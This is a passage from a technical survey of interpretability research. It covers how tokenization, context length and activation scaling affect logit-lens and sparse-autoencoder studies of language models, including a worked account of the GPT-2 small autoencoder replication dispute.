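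In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same machinery to answer questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its activations for the word "August" represent the months as a circle, but that circle is absent at the point where the model does the sum. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the August question into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, trained only on addition, could also steer its answers about months, although the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold.

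## Characters versus subwords in studies of how models represent words

Words raise the same problem as numbers. When a tokenizer splits "hugs" into characters, it isn't obvious which of the four activations represents the word, or whether any of them does.

Researchers can get activations for single characters by spelling out the text for a model trained on subwords, or by training a model on characters or bytes from the start. Computers store text as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. Findings from a subword model given spelled-out text may not hold for a model trained only on characters or bytes.

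### Subword models that rebuild words

Subword vocabularies also contain single letters, so an existing model can be given text split into characters without retraining. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, using three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two of the models performed well. The researchers wanted to know whether these models work with the characters directly or first recombine them into words.

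To find out, they adapted the *logit lens*, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally makes its prediction at the end. It multiplies the last layer's activation by an "unembedding" matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same thing early, with the activation $h^{(\ell)}$ from some layer $\ell$ in the middle:

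$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h^{(\ell)}\big).$$

This gives a ranking of tokens by how strongly the activation already points to each. Yang and colleagues replaced $U$ with the matrix of input embeddings, because they were looking for the word the model had taken in, not the word it was about to predict. They listed the top five tokens at every character position and calculated a recovery score for each layer:

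$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}.$$

$T$ is the set of distinct tokens in the normal version of the text, and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of tokens that appear in any top-five list in that layer. Suppose the normal tokens of "Alice hugs Bob." are "Alice", "hug", "s", "Bob" and the full stop. If all of them except "hug" appear in $P^{(\ell)}$, the score is 80%. This is slightly inflated because the definition counts the "s" and the full stop, which the model already received as single characters.

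Here are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with characters | Highest recovery in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

For tokens of five or more characters, which rule out trivial matches, the highest scores were 82% for Gemma, 72% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. The pattern across layers was much the same with lists of one to 20 tokens, with a stricter rule that counted a token only at its own characters, and with words cut into random fragments instead of letters.

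Qwen recovered the fewest words but lost the least accuracy, so the table doesn't show a simple link between recovery and accuracy. The layer where recovery happens matters more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest in its middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues found that stronger early recovery went with smaller losses within a model family, but they couldn't explain the differences between families.

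They ran two experiments to see whether the models use the rebuilt words. In one, they took the output vector $w_t$ of each normal token $t$ and removed that direction from the activations at the token's characters:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t .$$

The study erased word directions at every layer from a chosen one through the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started early and hardly at all when it started late. This fits the idea that the model needs the words early on, but a removal that starts early also covers more layers. The study did not compare this with removing an unrelated direction. It also used input vectors to detect words and output vectors to erase them, and in Qwen2.5-7B these come from separate matrices.

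The other experiment is more convincing. It blocked attention between characters of the same normal token, so that the letters of a word couldn't exchange information directly. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery in every model and data set. In one example, the spelled-out question was "What is the capital of France?", and the model gave "Paris" a probability above 0.999. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, and Rome and Berlin were next at 0.17 and 0.12. The model still answered with capitals, but it no longer clearly identified the country.

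This matters for anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from character positions. In "hugs", the activation at "s" can represent the whole word, but the activation at "h" can't, because the model hasn't reached the other letters yet. A feature active on that "s" might respond to the letter, the verb ending or the whole word. If it responds to the whole word, a label based only on the highlighted character would probably be wrong. The right layer for finding word features would also differ between Gemma and Llama. Yang and colleagues trained no autoencoders, so these are inferences from their results.

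### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Comparing a published character-level model with a published subword model wouldn't tell us much about the effect of tokenization, because the two models would also differ in training text, training time and architecture. Comparing Llama with Gemma couldn't isolate the effect of number tokens for the same reason.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, dealt with this by training 14 models with the same architecture, training text and training schedule but different tokenizers. Each has about one billion parameters outside its embeddings. Their starting values also match. The researchers merged all 14 vocabularies into one, assigned every entry a random vector, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. If "dog" is a token in two models, it starts from the same vector in both.

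None of the 14 models is character-level. One is byte-level, which is nearly the same for plain English text. It uses the 259-entry tokenizer of ByT5, an older model, and averages 4.40 tokens per English word, compared with 1.15 for the model with the mBERT tokenizer.

Besides their tokenizers, the models differed in how much text they trained on and how much text fit in a training sequence. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some models than in others, so the byte-level model trained on 100 GB of text and the model with the XGLM tokenizer on 477 GB. Every training sequence was 4,096 tokens long, which is 4,096 bytes for the byte-level model and nearly 20,000 for the XGLM one. Altıntaş and colleagues chose equal tokens because equal text would have meant unequal numbers of training steps. As a check, they also trained four models on equal amounts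 of text, and the differences in robustness remained.

The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, algorithm, and how they treat spaces, digits and accents. So a difference between two of these models is good evidence that the tokenizer matters, but weak evidence that token length is the reason.

Results from the suite so far are mostly about behaviour. Its tests use easy questions, with the text altered in ways that real users might alter it, and measure the share of accuracy each model loses. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model lost 4% of its accuracy, against an average of 11%. Across all types of change it lost 22%, slightly less than the average of 24%, and the 14 models ranged from 17% to 27%. The tests don't address how the models represent words internally.

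In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) had a byte-level model with one billion parameters copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes attended to the same position. No tokenizer had marked where the words ended, so the model must have learned to collect information there by itself.

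They then tested whether those summaries were enough for later computation. They cut the text into short spans, replaced the activations in each span with their average, and ran some of the layers on the resulting sequence, which was about a quarter of the original length, before returning to one activation per byte. Without retraining, the byte model performed nearly as well as before when layers 21 to 27 of 28 ran this way. The same procedure damaged a subword model's performance in almost every range of layers.

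The byte model's result is striking, but the contrast with the subword model is less informative than it looks. Four bytes make up roughly one subword token, while four subword tokens can make up several words, so the averaging probably destroyed more information in the subword model. The byte model, unlike the subword model, was also trained on averages of four neighbouring embeddings for the first 30% of its training. Wang and colleagues also gave the byte model extra learned vectors for short runs of bytes, which supplied some local structure from the outset. The claim that byte models can build word-like summaries holds up, but it is unclear how much of this ability comes from reading bytes and how much from the training recipe.

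### What a fair comparison of sparse autoencoders would need

None of these three studies trained sparse autoencoders, so they don't show whether a character-level model and a BPE model would yield the same dictionary of features. To test this, researchers would need two models that differ only in their tokenizers, as in TokSuite, and were trained on the same text. They would also have to solve three problems that don't arise when both autoencoders are trained on the same model.

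Collecting the same number of activations from each model would give the two autoencoders different amounts of text. A billion activations would cover about 230 million English words for the byte-level TokSuite model and about 870 million for the mBERT-tokenizer model. A feature for a rare word could then be missing from the byte-level dictionary simply because the word hardly ever appeared in that autoencoder's training data. Both autoencoders should therefore be trained on the same documents, cut into passages at the same places, even though this gives the byte-level one almost four times as many activations.

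A researcher must also decide how to match features that occur at different positions. In "Alice hugs Bob.", the word "hugs" occupies bytes 7 to 10. The subword model may have one activation for that span, while the byte model has four. A researcher could describe each byte-level feature by its highest value within the span, or by its value at byte 10, where the model has processed the whole word. The studies of word recovery and copying suggest that the last byte is a sensible choice, but the result could depend on this choice, so the experiment should try both methods. It would also need a baseline, such as how well two autoencoders trained on the same model match each other.

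The remaining problem is sparsity. L0 counts active features per token, which is misleading when tokens differ in length. Suppose "planet" is six tokens in one model and one token in the other:

| | Character model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| tokens in "planet" | 6 | 1 |
| L0 per token | 20 | 60 |
| active features, summed over the word | 120 | 60 |
| active features per byte | 20 | 10 |

By the usual measure, L0 per token, the character model's autoencoder is three times as sparse, but it uses twice as many feature activations to describe the same word. To match the subword model's 10 activations per byte, it would need an L0 of 10.

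Even this fix is imperfect. If the same 20 features are active on all six letters, the 120 activations involve only 20 distinct features, which a reader might reasonably call the simpler description. It would be best to train autoencoders at several levels of sparsity and report both the activations per byte and the number of distinct features per word.

Measures of reconstruction quality need the same care because they also average over tokens. Wang and colleagues found that their byte model predicted 56.6% of bytes with a loss below 0.1 bits, compared with 16.3% for their subword model. After "plane", for example, the "t" in "planet" may be easy to predict. An average over byte positions includes many such easy cases, so researchers should report the rise in next-token loss in bits per byte for both models.

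The features found in a DNA model can depend closely on how the sequence is split into tokens. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, reads one nucleotide (one letter of the genetic code) per token. Its developers and Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on it and found features that match known biology, including the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps, and introns, the parts it cuts out. With one token per letter, a feature can switch on exactly at such a boundary. In a model whose tokens were blocks of six letters, the boundary would often fall inside a token, and deleting one letter at the start of the sequence would change every later block. That model might still represent the boundary, but its features couldn't have the same positions, and they may not divide up the sequence in the same way. The Evo 2 features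 are good evidence about Evo 2, but whether they describe DNA models in general is an open question.

Comparisons of prediction scores can't answer that question either, because two models can allow equally good predictions and still have very different features. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested probes on 40 DNA models, including 11 pairs that matched in architecture and training corpus but not in tokenization. No tokenization scheme was best overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, BPE and fixed-length blocks differed by an average of only 0.006 in five pairs, while single-letter tokens scored 0.033 and 0.038 higher than BPE in two others.

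### The single-token filter and the "works in English" claim

Researchers can also bring tokenization into a study through the words they choose to test. In the best-known example, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages.

In the main task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" (flower) and a space for the answer. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer to the last position in the prompt. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, probability was spread nearly evenly across the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

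For this to work, they needed words whose language they could recognize from a token. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. Most were nouns. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian, and discarded any word that began with the same token as its English version, such as the French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". This left the following words for the repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks:

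| Language | Words | Single tokens in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |

Where a word had several tokens, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it:

$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w)} P(\text{next token} = t).$$

For "flower", the sum includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", with and without a space in front.

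This procedure could favour English because the logit lens can only express an activation in tokens. If the middle layers hold an idea of a flower that belongs to no language, the lens can express it in English with the single token "flower", since the filter guarantees that each English word has its own token. Most of the Russian words don't have one, so the lens can only show their opening fragments, which also begin many unrelated words and may not be close to the idea at all. The filter also selects for common nouns, so if models treat nouns differently from words like "of" and "the", the results will generalize poorly to the rest of the language.

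Wendler and colleagues noticed part of this. When the task was to repeat a word, English came first for German, French and Russian, but Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it. They suggested that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. Their additional test in Estonian is evidence against this, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian behaved most like Chinese on the repetition task.

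The Chinese result is the strongest evidence against the worry about tokens. Every Chinese word had its own token, just like its English counterpart, and English still came first in translation and in the fill-in-the-blank task, so unequal tokenization can't explain that result. For Chinese, the filter made the comparison fairer but limited it to a small and unusual set of words.

The paper's conclusion was also more careful than its title. The researchers found that only around 20% of each activation pointed toward the vectors for output tokens until the last layers, and the logit lens can't detect the rest. They concluded that Llama-2 works with concepts closer to English than to other languages, not that it translates everything into English and back.

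### Full sentences, other models and other scripts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, dropped the restriction to single-token answers. They had four newer models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens output. For Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for prepositions and articles.

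So English readouts don't depend on one-token answers, but testing on a list of nouns makes them look more universal than they are. The test is looser than the one for Llama-2 because it checks only whether the English word appears, not whether it is more likely than the word in the other language. Some matches, such as "water", can't be interpreted because the word is the same in Dutch and English.

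Schut and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't rely on the logit lens, by adding vectors to models' activations to push their sentences toward a topic. When the output wasn't in English, vectors made from English text still worked better than vectors made from text in the output language. If the models' concepts were neutral between languages, all the vectors should have worked about equally well.

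The inner language isn't always English, though. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on word translation. In English-to-Chinese translation, English dominated most layers of Llama 3.1 8B. English was also the strongest language in the small version of Aya-23, but other languages appeared too, including Japanese, which wasn't part of the task. Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese.

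That last result could reflect Chinese-LLaMA-2's vocabulary as well as its training text. The model was trained on more Chinese, but its vocabulary also gained 20,000 tokens, so the logit lens could detect more Chinese tokens. The example is also a weak test because the input was in English and the output in Chinese, so both languages could be expected to appear.

At least some of what looks like a preference for English in models may be a preference for the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had models rewrite words from Malayalam, an Indian language, in five other non-Latin scripts. In the later layers, the logit lens often gave pieces of the word in Latin letters. For "kaduva", the Malayalam word for tiger, the pieces were "ka", "adu" and "va", which aren't English words.

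Tokenization affects this measure too. Gurgurov and colleagues took their illustration from Llama-2 because its tokenizer has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split these characters into bytes, which makes the logit lens output hard to read. Latin-script tokens could then stand out partly because they are the only legible ones. The researchers also intervened on the model. When they copied the outputs of just five attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari, Llama 3.1 8B switched from Latin script to Devanagari every time, provided the copying continued throughout the answer. They found no similarly small set of heads for Latin script. This is evidence that the asymmetry between scripts exists in the model and not just in the logit lens output.

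The most detailed challenge to the original picture, on the order of events, comes from Qian and Scherrer's *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026). They looked for full passages that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They then copied the activation at the end of the good run's prompt into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a good run on a different passage.

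They began with cases where the good run was a translation into English and the bad run was not. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, and its similarity to the correct English translation jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Copying an activation from the wrong passage worked just as well, raising the similarity from 7.8 to 28.5. The copying therefore transferred the choice of English but no information about the passage.

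Content appeared one layer later. When both runs had the same target language, the right passage beat the wrong one by only 0.4 points at layer 16 but by 4.4 at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy when copying from the right question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy when copying from the wrong one stayed near chance. The model didn't settle on a specific language other than English until around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models.

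If this is right, a signal for English is present before the content is, so the English in the middle layers isn't simply a concept with an English label. The copying experiment alone doesn't establish that English is the default, because the prompts in the good runs asked for English, so Qian and Scherrer also rely on the logit lens. They also tried to find the English signal with sparse autoencoders. A single direction in the activations reproduced the signal's effect, but no set of features did, so a researcher who looked only at features might have missed it.

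These studies narrow the claim about Llama-2. English appears in the middle layers of several models trained mostly on English, including when they process full sentences. But the effect is strongest for nouns and verbs, weaker in models with more balanced training, and partly dependent on script. The single-token filter selected the kind of word that shows the effect best, but it didn't create the effect.

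It is still unclear how much of the preference for English in models' middle layers comes from the tokenizer and how much from the training text. The TokSuite models can be used to find out because they have different tokenizers but were all trained on the same mixture of five languages, 40% of it English. An average Turkish word takes 1.69 tokens with the XGLM tokenizer, 6.49 with ByT5's, and somewhere in between with the others. If English appears less often in the middle layers of models with more whole Turkish words in their vocabularies, part of the preference comes from the tokenizer. If it appears equally often in all of them, the training text is the more likely cause.

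## Context length and the GPT-2 sparse autoencoders

Unlike the tokenizer, the context length is the researcher's choice. In 2024, this setting led two researchers to very different conclusions about the same sparse autoencoders. They resolved the disagreement in the comments below the release announcement, where both the wrong explanations and the right one are on record.

### The failed replication

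*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Joseph Bloom, 2024) announced twelve autoencoders, one for the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small. Each had about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. GPT-2 small's next-token loss was about 3.3 with its original activations. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer, the loss ranged from 3.32 at layer 0 to 3.57 at layer 11, which Bloom considered pretty good.

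His list of training settings covered the number of features, the sparsity penalty, the learning rate, the amount of text and the buffer for shuffling activations, but not the context length, which was 128 tokens. He gave the same list in *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the page where people download the autoencoders.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, ran his own evaluation code on layers 1 and 7. His L0 matched Bloom's, and his explained variance was slightly lower, probably because Bloom's code hadn't subtracted the average activation first. But his losses were much worse than Bloom's. He thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's.

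Marks first suspected padding. Filler tokens are easy to predict, so including them would have made Bloom's average loss look too good. Bloom replied that he used hardly any padding, and suggested that Marks might have the wrong layer or different text. But Marks had already checked that he was extracting the right activations, and when he switched to Bloom's data set the loss at layer 1 was still very bad. Bloom also generated some text with a reconstruction in place, found it about as good as usual, and took this as evidence against a high loss. (If his samples were short, this check couldn't have caught the problem.)

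Next, Bloom loaded one of Marks's autoencoders into his own code and got terrible results. The results became reasonable when he added back an offset that his code subtracts from every activation, so he thought he had found the bug. But Marks's code subtracted the same offset, and the correction helped with only some of Marks's autoencoders. Bloom conceded that he had been too hasty.

Logan Riggs, who had also tried to reproduce the results, found the cause. His scores were close to Bloom's for the first 128 tokens of a passage and much worse after that. Bloom had evaluated on passages of 128 tokens, the same length he used in training, while Marks had used passages of any length. When Marks limited his own evaluation to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's result. (They also disagreed about the squared error, but that came mostly from how each of them scaled it.)

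So both sets of losses were correct. Bloom's covered only the first 128 tokens of a passage, an eighth of the 1,024 that GPT-2 small can accept, but nobody could have known this from the announcement alone.

### Why GPT-2 and not Pythia

The likely culprit is the way GPT-2 keeps track of word order. Before the first layer, it adds two learned vectors:

$$x_t = E(w_t) + P(t).$$

Here $E(w_t)$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, and $P(t)$ is a vector that depends only on the position. Bloom's layer 0 autoencoder has to reconstruct this sum, and some of its features respond to position. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note, is about those features.

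Suppose "Bob" appears at position 50 in one passage and at position 500 in another. The token embedding $E$ is the same, but the position vectors $P(50)$ and $P(500)$ differ. An autoencoder trained on 128-token passages has had many training examples containing $P(50)$ but none containing $P(500)$. Any part of $P(500)$ that its features can't express becomes reconstruction error. The unfamiliar vector can also increase the activation of features unrelated to "Bob".

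Pythia, a family of open models, uses *rotary* position embeddings instead. It adds no position vector to the residual stream. Attention heads decide where to look by comparing a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k$ from each earlier one, and rotary embeddings rotate both by an angle that depends on position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k,$$

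so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens, not on where they are in the passage. "Bob" starts with the same activation at position 50 and position 500.

Marks had trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M, also with passages of up to 128 tokens. When he plotted the loss by position for layer 1, it didn't get worse after position 128. He guessed that this might be due to the difference in position embeddings, or to his training passages varying in length, with the shorter ones padded on the left. A reply in the same thread suggested that learned embeddings and short training passages together caused the problem, and that changing either would fix it.

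None of them tested these explanations. They showed that quality collapses after position 128 for Bloom's autoencoders but not for one of Marks's. The two cases differ in language model and training recipe as well as in position embeddings. A more convincing test would be to retrain Bloom's autoencoders on 1,024-token passages, or to subtract $P(t)$ before the autoencoder and add it back afterwards.

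The position vectors may not explain everything. Activations at layer 0 are about ten times smaller than those at any later layer, so $P(t)$ by itself is only a small part of what the later autoencoders have to reconstruct. This objection isn't decisive, because the layers in between can amplify positional information or combine it with something else.

### Damage by position and by layer

Later that month, Bloom helped test the same autoencoders more thoroughly, using 100,000 tokens of web text in passages of 1,024 tokens and recording the results at every position. Reconstruction error, L0 and the rise in next-token loss all followed reasonable trends up to position 128, then rose sharply. After that point, the autoencoders were using more features but reconstructing the activations less accurately. The activations were, if anything, very slightly smaller late in a passage than early on,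 so unusual size can't be the reason.

The autoencoders for layers 1 to 4 degraded most. The layer 0 autoencoder was reliable only up to about its training length, while the one for the last layer still worked well at around 200 tokens. This pattern is compatible with position vectors being the cause, since their direct contribution is largest in the early layers.

Two reading tests show this in practice. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right, and replacing activations with reconstructions did little harm in the early layers but noticeable harm in the late ones. In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a missing noun after 20 sentences of a story, which is usually well over 128 tokens. GPT-2 small got 41.9% right. It got almost none right with an early layer reconstructed, and kept about two thirds of its accuracy with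 a late layer reconstructed.

The early autoencoders look like the best of the set on LAMBADA but useless on the children's stories. The two tests differ in the kind of text and the kind of answer as well as in length, so length may not explain the whole reversal. But it is the most likely explanation, because accuracy collapsed in the early layers, where the damage after position 128 was also worst.

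### Longer passages in newer models

Llama Scope is a public set of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with rotary embeddings. Its developers trained the autoencoders on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on passages of up to 8,192. Reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 rose from 50 to 55. These effects were far milder than those in GPT-2, where the length also increased eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The difference fits the explanation based on position embeddings, although the Llama autoencoders were also trained on much longer passages than the GPT-2 ones.

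Even when the lengths match, quality varies with position in a passage. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error by position for some Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start and rose steeply over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For the residual stream, it took longer to level off, and for MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly do local work such as recognizing short phrases. The rise in next-token loss was too noisy to show much, though it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens.

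This means an average score can depend on passage length even if nothing goes wrong in long passages. Suppose a hypothetical autoencoder's error is 0.5 at each of the first 50 positions and 1.0 everywhere after that. Its average error is 0.80 over 128 tokens and 0.98 over 1,024. That is about 21% worse, even though the autoencoder is the same and every position is within its training range. Bloom had noticed that the number of active features sometimes grows over the course of a prompt, and he thought this might make short passages easier to reconstruct with few features.

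Context length also affects comparisons in recent work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and other released autoencoders on 128-token passages, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones Lieberum and colleagues computed on 1,024-token passages.

### When training length hardly matters

The best evidence that context length can be unimportant comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. In an ordinary autoencoder, each token gets its own set of active features and nothing carries over. Luo and colleagues gave every feature a memory:

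$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's activation on the current token and $h_t$ is the running value used for the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns a separate $\lambda$ for each feature, which sets how much of the old value carries over to the next token. A feature for a single word should have a $\lambda$ near zero, and a feature for a document's topic should have a high one.

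Luo and colleagues concluded that context length had a marginal effect on how long a memory the autoencoder learned. They trained on Pythia 160M with passages of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, keeping the number of tokens per training step roughly constant, and the median $\lambda$ rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. The choice of model mattered much more, with a median of 0.125 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia and 0.338 for the 12-billion-parameter one. They used 256 tokens for their main experiments.

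The result is solid for typical features but less informative than it looks. With a $\lambda$ of 0.15, a feature that stops activating loses 98% of its value in two tokens, and a 32-token passage is long enough to learn that. The 95th percentile of $\lambda$ rose from 0.394 to 0.502, but even at 0.502, only about 3% of the value is left after five tokens. If long passages matter, they should matter for the features that decay most slowly. Luo and colleagues define "slow" features as the top 1%, but the ranges they report for different passage lengths stop at the 95th percentile.

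Pythia also has rotary embeddings, and the experiment compared what the autoencoders had learned, not how well they worked on passages longer than those they were trained on. Its findings therefore don't conflict with the GPT-2 result.

### Example texts that no longer activate their feature

Researchers also cut text when interpreting a feature. They usually look at passages where the feature is active and keep only a few words around the active token for readability. A feature that depends on text before those words may not be active on the shortened passage.

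A researcher in the discussion of Bloom's autoencoders mentioned a feature that is active inside questions beginning with "which". If the feature is active on the twentieth token of such a question, and the example keeps only ten tokens on either side, the word "which" is cut off. Neither a model reading the example nor a person trying to label the feature then has any sign that the text comes from that kind of question.

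Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, encountered this problem while measuring how reliably a feature activates on texts that resemble its examples. They searched 128-token passages for places where a feature was active, kept ten tokens on each side, and collected 15 snippets per feature. A language model then wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's score was the share that activated it.

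Some of the autoencoders came from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight kinds of test for sparse autoencoders. Tian and colleagues noticed that some of the example texts distributed with that collection didn't reliably activate their own features, "likely due to truncation". They decided to drop every feature that failed on more than a tenth of its shortened examples. This removed a large share of the features:

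| Autoencoders | Features dropped |
|---|---|
| SAEBench collection (112 autoencoders) | 35.6% |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | 51.0% |
| Gemma Scope, 262,000 features | 66.6% |
| Gemma Scope, 1 million features | 78.8% |

In the SAEBench collection, the average score was 0.830 before the cut and 0.983 after it. Without the check, many features would have looked unreliable when the problem may have been the snippets. But Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the check favors simple features that don't need much context, and those might have scored well anyway. Their main finding, that larger dictionaries have less reliable features, held for every cutoff they tried.

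Truncation is a reasonable explanation, but they didn't confirm it by testing the same features on longer snippets. They do have related evidence from the generated texts, about 30% of which had at most five tokens before the one that should have activated the feature. Most of these texts still activated it, but they failed more often than texts with a longer lead-in. Shortening a text also moves the remaining tokens closer to its start, so the effects of lost context and changed position are hard to separate.

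The same limit applies to anyone who browses features online. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring autoencoder features, lists a context length of 128 for Bloom's layer 0 autoencoder and takes the example texts for that autoencoder's features from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If a feature were active mainly on the later pages of a long document, its examples on Neuronpedia would be unrepresentative or missing.

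### Reusing a released autoencoder

Papers still report context length unevenly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives a maximum of 1,024 tokens for its autoencoders, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) truncates every document to the same length. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "fixed-length chunks" made by a library's standard procedure, with default settings unless otherwise specified, so a reader has to find the right version of the library to learn the length.

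*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a large release that covers every layer of seven Qwen models, reports the number of features and how many are active at once, but its description of training omits the context length. The training text is also private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders trained for related models on a public data set, and presents the public data as an advantage for reproducibility. Public data does help, but anyone repeating the training would also need the context length.

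| Autoencoders | Language model | Tokens per training passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, 2024 | GPT-2 small | 128 |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought*, January 2026 | Qwen3 (0.6B and 4B) | fixed, set by a library |
| *Qwen-Scope*, May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | not given with the training settings |
| Luo and colleagues, July 2026 | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B and others | 256 |
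| *Your LLM, Your Style*, August 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | up to 1,024 |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, October 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | up to 1,024 |

A context length of "up to 1,024" tokens can produce different training data from a context length of exactly 1,024. If a researcher joins documents and cuts the result into equal passages, every position appears equally often in the training data. If each document stays separate and half of them are shorter than 500 tokens, positions after 500 appear at most half as often as the first ones. The autoencoder then trains on fewer examples from late positions, even though the stated maximum is the same.

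Context length clearly matters for GPT-2 small. Anyone who uses Bloom's autoencoders should keep passages to 128 tokens or train new ones, especially for the early layers. For models with rotary embeddings, limited evidence suggests a modest loss of quality at up to eight times the training length. That probably won't stop a researcher from finding a feature, but a 12% difference in error is enough to reverse a close comparison between two autoencoders.

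To reuse an autoencoder safely, a reader needs to know the training length, how the researchers handled shorter documents, what kind of position embeddings the model has, and how long the evaluation passages and example texts were. If some of this is missing, the reader can quickly test the autoencoder by running it on passages several times longer than the likely training length and plotting both reconstruction error and L0 by position. In GPT-2, the break near position 128 was obvious once somebody looked at each position separately. Marks suggested that releases might report the loss both at the training length and on passages of arbitrary length.

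## Activation scaling, outlier tokens and the variance a sparse autoencoder explains

Activations vary in size between layers, as in GPT-2 small, and between tokens. Their size changes the balance between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity when an autoencoder is trained. A few tokens with enormous activations can also account for nearly all of the variance, so an autoencoder that reconstructs those tokens well can score almost perfectly on variance explained even if it reconstructs the others poorly.

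### The same penalty at different scales

The basic training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation by a constant $c$. The autoencoder can keep the same features and multiply its offsets and feature strengths by $c$. The error then grows by $c^2$ but the penalty only by $c$:

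$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|z\|_1 = c^2\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\Big).$$

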